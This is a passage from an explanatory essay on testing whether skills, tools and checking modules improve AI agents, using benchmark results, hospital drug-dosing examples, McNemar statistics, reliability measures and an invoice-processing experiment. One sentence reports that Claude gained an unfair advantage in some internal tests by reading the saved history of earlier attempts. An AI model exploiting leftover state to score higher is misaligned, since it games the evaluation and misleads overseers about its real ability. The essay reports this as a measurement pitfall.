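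In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much skills help on 87 professional tasks, each graded pass or fail by a program. They tested 18 combinations of a model and an agent program, such as Claude Code or OpenHands, and ran each task three times with skills and three times without. The skills had to cover a class of problems, and the researchers rejected any that gave away a task's solution. On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%.

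| Field | Tasks | Passed without skills (%) | Passed with skills (%) | Share of failures removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0 | 70.8 | 50 |
| Media production | 5 | 23.3 | 47.4 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5 | 48.4 | 27 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9 | 39.6 | 21 |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 21 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6 | 49.2 | 19 |
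| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 18 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7 | 55.4 | 18 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skills help most with procedures that are rare in models' training data, such as processing scientific signals, and least in software and mathematics, which are better covered. This is plausible, but a few tasks can strongly affect a field's average. For example, skills raised the pass rate on one cybersecurity task from zero to 81.5%.

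If general models were learning these procedures themselves, skills should help stronger models less, but the results only partly fit this. The six combinations that passed more than 40% of tasks without skills gained 13 points on average, while the nine in the middle gained 20. But the three weakest combinations also gained only 13 points, probably because they had trouble following the instructions. GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, the strongest without skills, still gained 16 points.

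Some of the gain may come from learning what the tests required. Among the ten tasks that improved most, useful skills often specified an exact file format. A better model couldn't necessarily guess the format, just as it couldn't guess a hospital's own rules for labelling notes. The study didn't compare skills with other text of the same length, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the procedures.

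More instructions didn't always help. Standard-length skills raised the pass rate by 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by only 0.7. Skills made 13 of the 87 tasks worse, sometimes by prescribing a needlessly complex method. Agents may also benefit less in ordinary use, where they have to find the right skill. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that performance dropped substantially when agents had to choose which skills to load, and again when irrelevant ones were mixed in.

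### Models that write their own modules

Li and colleagues also had three leading agents write their own skills before starting each task. All three did worse than they had with no skills.

| Agent | Change with people's skills (points) | Change with its own skills (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 | −11.5 |

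Some of these skills contained mistakes stated with confidence. In other cases, the agent never found the skill it had written, or did less work on the task because it had spent effort writing the skill. The result therefore doesn't mean the instructions were always bad, and better software might fix some of these problems.

It is too early to tell whether models are getting better at this. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of SkillsBench. But the benchmark's tasks and skills have changed since then, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing scores from different versions.

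A general model that can run code can write a Cockcroft-Gault calculator in one line, so a hospital may no longer need a separate tool for the arithmetic. But if the model remembers an outdated formula, as some did on MedCalc-Bench, its program will run correctly and still give the wrong result. A calculator that hasn't changed since a pharmacist checked it avoids that risk. Code written by a model is easier to trust when something independent tests it, as Lean does for proofs.

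### How much will general models absorb?

There is a good case that general models will eventually absorb most modules. AlphaGeometry's specialised design was ahead of general models for about a year and a half. By 2025, reasoning models could name some molecules without the tools that GPT-4o had needed a year earlier. In medicine, general models with search beat two products built for doctors.

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more general version of this argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that methods that use growing computing power have repeatedly overtaken methods built on human knowledge of a field, including in chess, Go and speech recognition. On this view, a team may spend months writing a procedure for five agents that the next model makes unnecessary. Anthropic's customers had a similar experience when a single agent with skills replaced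 their teams of subagents.

"Absorb" can mean two things. A general model can do a module's work itself, as when it finds a geometry proof without AlphaGeometry. Or a company can build the module into its model, as with web search. Users then no longer have to connect the search engine themselves, but the answer depends on it as much as before, and it can still return an outdated page.

Modules are most worth keeping when they supply information a model can't get by reasoning, such as this morning's creatinine result, a new reaction's yield or the list of patients who came back. People also tend to give better models harder work, so a tool that no longer helps with exam questions may still help with research tasks like those in Crucible.

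Whether a check is still worth running as models improve depends partly on its cost. Suppose a wrong dose causes an average of $10,000 in harm, and a check catches 90% of wrong doses. The check prevents an average of $90 of harm per dose if the model gets one dose in 100 wrong, but only 90 cents if it gets one in 10,000 wrong. At the lower error rate, running a calculator would still be worth it, but five minutes of a pharmacist's time might not be.

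The hospital might keep the pharmacist anyway, for accountability rather than accuracy. If the man takes 150 mg of dabigatran and has a serious bleed, his family or a court may ask who approved the dose and which creatinine result and label version they used. A more accurate model makes this situation less likely but doesn't provide those answers. The hospital can find them in the logged database lookup and the pharmacist's signature, so both are useful even if neither makes the average dose any more accurate.

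## How can a team test whether a module is worth adding?

To test whether a label search, a calculator or a checking agent improves its dosing system, a hospital can run the same cases with and without that module. It should start with the errors a general model makes on its own, because a team that builds the modules first doesn't know which errors they need to fix.

### Starting from the errors

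The first step is to collect representative cases with known answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, written so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. That many tasks are enough early on, when most changes have large effects. But testing only on past failures can't show whether a module makes previously correct answers wrong, so the hospital also needs a sample of its ordinary patient cases.

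The test should include some cases that don't need the module. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions the model should answer from memory, because a test with only questions that need a search rewards a model for always searching. The team should also set some cases aside for a final test, because modules adjusted to fit one set of cases will look better on that set than on new patients.

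The second step is to run the best current general model with one carefully written prompt and read its answers, because a low score may come from a faulty test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. The grader had rejected answers such as 96.12 because the answer key listed 96.124991…, and some tasks were ambiguous. After Anthropic fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive agent program, the score rose to 95%. A team that trusted the first score might have spent months building modules to fix a problem caused largely by the test and the set-up.

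Next, someone who knows the field sorts the remaining errors by cause. Suppose the model gets 40 of the hospital's 200 cases wrong.

| Cause of the error | Errors | Possible remedy | Largest possible gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose band or missed interaction | 24 | Label search | 12 |
| Old or wrong value taken from the record | 9 | Extraction model | 4.5 |
| Arithmetic or unit slip | 5 | Calculator | 2.5 |
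| Required step left out | 2 | Checklist in the prompt | 1 |

With these invented figures, the calculator could add at most 2.5 points, so the hospital should not begin with it. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives a real example of such a limit. Models translated problems into formal code for a solver, and 1,495 of 5,966 translations were wrong. Only 265 of these failed to run, while the rest ran normally but described the wrong problem. A module that reacts to the solver's error messages could therefore raise accuracy from 75% to 79% at best.

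The team then adds one module at a time and reruns every case, including those the model already got right. Once the system is complete, the team removes each module in turn, because modules can duplicate each other. For example, a unit check and an agent that compares inputs with the record might both catch the same five errors. Removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both would bring all five errors back, so the team has to test the remaining modules again after each removal.

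### Conditions for a fair comparison

The system with the module and the model without it need the same information, which the oncology agent and its baseline did not have. If a module that searches drug labels beats a prompt that lacks the current label, pasting the right page into the prompt might work just as well.

The budgets should match too, because the effort setting alone can change results a lot. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in a simulated organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. A team that ran its direct prompt at low effort could wrongly credit its modules with a gain of that size. But *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that more effort brought no improvement in 21 of 36 comparisons with older models, so the team should try several effort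 settings for the baseline and keep the best.

Both sides should also use a current model. The 13-tool toolbox that raised gpt-4o-mini's average by seven points added less than one point to gpt-5-mini's. Specialised designs can likewise fall behind simple ones. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared agents that diagnose faults in computer systems. For every published, hand-crafted agent, it found a simple general-purpose set-up that was more accurate and cost no more.

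Developers may spend weeks refining their own system and only a few minutes on the baseline's prompts, which makes the comparison unfair. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that better prompts changed the ranking of models on five of seven benchmarks. In *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026), rankings with prompts tuned for each model were only weakly related to rankings with the default prompts. Tuning also lowered some scores, so the team should check the tuned prompt on cases it didn't use for tuning.

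Finally, the judges have to know the field, and ideally don't know which system wrote each answer. When GPT-4 was the judge, it rated its own fluent answers above ChemCrow's, but chemists found the errors in GPT-4's answers. Anthropic recommends grading with ordinary code where possible, and checking any model used as a judge against experts. It also suggests letting that model answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. Each run also needs a clean start, because in some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the saved history of earlier attempts.

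### Measuring reliability

Suppose the hospital's system recalculates the 70-year-old man's dose at eight monthly reviews and is right 90% of the time, independently at each one. The chance that all eight doses are right is

0.9⁸ = 0.43

To get all eight reviews right 90% of the time, the system would have to get each one right 98.7% of the time. Developers call the chance that all *k* attempts succeed pass^*k*, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@*k*. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. It is misleading for a dose, because nobody at the bedside knows which attempt was right.

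Average accuracy doesn't determine the all-of-*k* score, so the team has to run each case several times. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task and measured consistency as the average over tasks of

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeed on a task. The result is 1 for a task the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 for one it passes half the time.

| System with 90% average accuracy | Cases right on all eight runs (%) | Consistency |
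|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time on every case | 43 | 0.64 |
| Always right on 90% of cases, always wrong on the rest | 90 | 1.00 |

Most real systems probably fall between these two. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency in all 15 models they tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They also ran every task with five rewordings of the instructions and with artificial tool faults. Most agents handled the faults well, but some were sensitive to wording. The hospital's tests should therefore include the different ways its doctors phrase a request.

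Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the system says it is 90% sure on each of 50 cases and gets 35 right, its accuracy is 70% and it is overconfident by 20 points. A system that reports 86% confidence on every case and gets 86% right is well calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the hospital tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. For that, the hospital needs discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination on GAIA's general assistant tasks has not improved and has become worse in some of the newest models.

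Discrimination, or how well a system's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors, determines how much the system gains by abstaining. For example, a system might make 28 errors in 200 cases and refer the 40 cases it is least sure of to a pharmacist. If those 40 include 20 of the errors, the system is right on 95% of the cases it still answers. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 40 will include only about six errors, and its accuracy on the rest will stay at about 86%. The team should therefore report both the share of cases the system answers and its accuracy on them.

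A team needs to measure the severity of errors separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* describes most agent failures as benign and a few as catastrophic, so Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting both the frequency and severity of errors, and setting minimum acceptable results before the test begins. A team that sets these minimums afterwards may be tempted to choose ones its system has already met.

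If none of 200 test patients gets a dangerous dose, the true rate of dangerous doses could still be about 1.5%. The hospital can learn more by adding cases where such errors are likely, such as patients who take dronedarone and have a clearance near 50, and reporting their results separately.

### A paired test on 200 cases

Suppose the hospital has finished its modular system and runs it on the same 200 cases as the direct prompt.

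| | Modular system right | Modular system wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct prompt right** | 150 | 10 |
| **Direct prompt wrong** | 22 | 18 |

The modular system gets 172 of 200 cases right (86%), and the direct prompt gets 160 right (80%). The modules fix 22 of the direct prompt's errors and introduce 10 new ones. The two systems are both right or both wrong on the other 168 cases, so those cases favor neither.

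McNemar's test uses only the 32 disagreements. If the two systems were equally accurate, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin. The exact version of the test calculates how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 22 to 10, in either direction:

*p* = 2 × [C(32, 0) + C(32, 1) + … + C(32, 10)] / 2³² = 0.050

Here C(32, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 32 disagreements. A split this uneven would happen about one time in 20 by luck alone.

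Before rounding, *p* is 0.0501, which just misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. No important decision should depend on so small a difference, especially as the exact test is stricter than the 5% cutoff implies. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, checked it in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference. The cutoff allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%, but the test's rate never exceeded 3.7%. They recommend a "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split. For the hospital, that gives 0.050 − 0.015 = 0.035. The team should choose a version before it sees the results, so that it isn't tempted to pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

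Treating 86% and 80% as results from two separate groups of patients would give a *p* of 0.11, but this ignores that both systems faced the same easy and hard cases. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) estimate that the same mistake can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in comparisons between a model and a compressed copy of itself. In the hospital's comparison, the factor is about 1.3.

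The hospital has moderate evidence that the modular system is more accurate on patients like these. The estimated gain is 6 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 11.5. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the modules help, because *p* doesn't measure that probability. The result also doesn't show which module helped, or whether the 10 new errors are more dangerous than the 22 old ones.

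Someone should therefore read all 10 cases. If the label search returned the page on leg clots in most of them, the team may be able to fix the search. Some of the new errors may be due to chance, since a model can give a different answer when it runs again. Kübler and colleagues point out that results on individual questions often change even when the model has not. Rerunning the 10 cases several times under both systems would help to separate chance errors from those the modules caused.

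Running all 200 cases five times would not give the hospital 1,000 independent cases, because the same cases would be hard in every run. The US standards agency NIST has tested a statistical method that accounts for this on results from 22 models and three benchmarks. The method often estimated the uncertainty more precisely than the usual techniques.

Adding more patients would help more than repeating runs. If the true gain is 6 points and the systems disagree on 16% of cases, a test with 200 cases will reach *p* < 0.05 only about half the time. Reaching it 80% of the time would take between 350 and 400 cases. Testing many modules also raises the risk of a false positive, since each extra test adds another chance of one.

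### What a correct answer costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the cost of a correct answer as

cost per attempt / share of attempts that succeed

If the direct prompt costs 4 cents per case and the modular system 20 cents, a correct answer costs 5 cents from the first and about 23 cents from the second. The hospital also needs the cost of each additional correct answer:

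(20 − 4) cents / (0.86 − 0.80) = $2.67

That is very cheap if the additional answer prevents a bleed, but not if it corrects a typing error in a form. If the modules cost $20,000 a year to maintain and the hospital handles 50,000 cases a year, upkeep adds 40 cents per case and raises the cost of each additional correct answer to $9.33.

Erol and colleagues assume that a user can keep trying until an attempt succeeds, which requires someone to recognise a correct answer. A programmer can often do that by running tests. For a drug dose, the hospital has to add the cost of a pharmacist's review or of the harm from undetected errors. Erol and colleagues also found that, with models from 2024 and early 2025, majority voting and having a model revise its own answer rarely improved results enough to justify the added cost.

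The last few points of accuracy can be expensive. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, one simple setup diagnosed 85.6% of faults correctly for about 5 cents each, while the most accurate one reached 88.9% for about 26 cents. Each additional correct diagnosis cost about $6.30. A company would gladly pay that to end a serious outage. But the two setups differed by only three diagnoses out of 90, so the gain may not be real.

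*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) ordered agents on seven benchmarks so that each agent was more expensive and scored higher than the one before it. In 27 of the 35 comparisons between neighboring agents, the data weren't sufficient to tell whether the more expensive agent was really more accurate.

### An experiment with supplier invoices

In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, published by the World Economic Forum in August 2026, Teo describes a test of this kind. It was part of a master's project at MIT with an unnamed company that processes more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year. Teo and a co-author built a system of agents that investigates invoice errors and passes the cases it can't resolve to a person. They ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices.

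The most capable and expensive combination did worst, resolving 91% of the 44 invoices without human help. A budget combination resolved 95%, and a mid-priced one resolved them all. Every failure was in duplicate detection, where the model had to weigh five competing rules. The most capable model hesitated over borderline matches that a simpler one flagged.

These percentages correspond to four failures, two and none. When the most expensive combination is compared with the mid-priced one, there are four disagreements, all in favour of the mid-priced one, and the exact McNemar test gives

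*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The experiment shows that a company can't assume the most capable models will be better at this work, which matters when they cost several times as much. It doesn't show that they are worse, and Teo says the results are not a final ranking. The measure also counts asking for help as a failure. If the borderline invoices were hard to judge, passing them to a person might have been the right decision, particularly if the alternative was to block a legitimate payment.

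Replacing the premium document reader with a cheaper one, while keeping the same premium reasoning agent, increased computation by about 68% per invoice because the agent had to clean up messier text first. Testing the cheaper reader alone would have shown the saving but not the extra computation.

The team also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor checked each output and could send work back. The supervisor made the system slower and used more computation, but the two designs resolved the same invoices. Because the test had only 44 cases, the designs could still differ on up to about 7% of similar invoices. Teo adds that the test invoices had clearly defined errors, and that a second attempt might help with the ambiguous ones that people find hardest.
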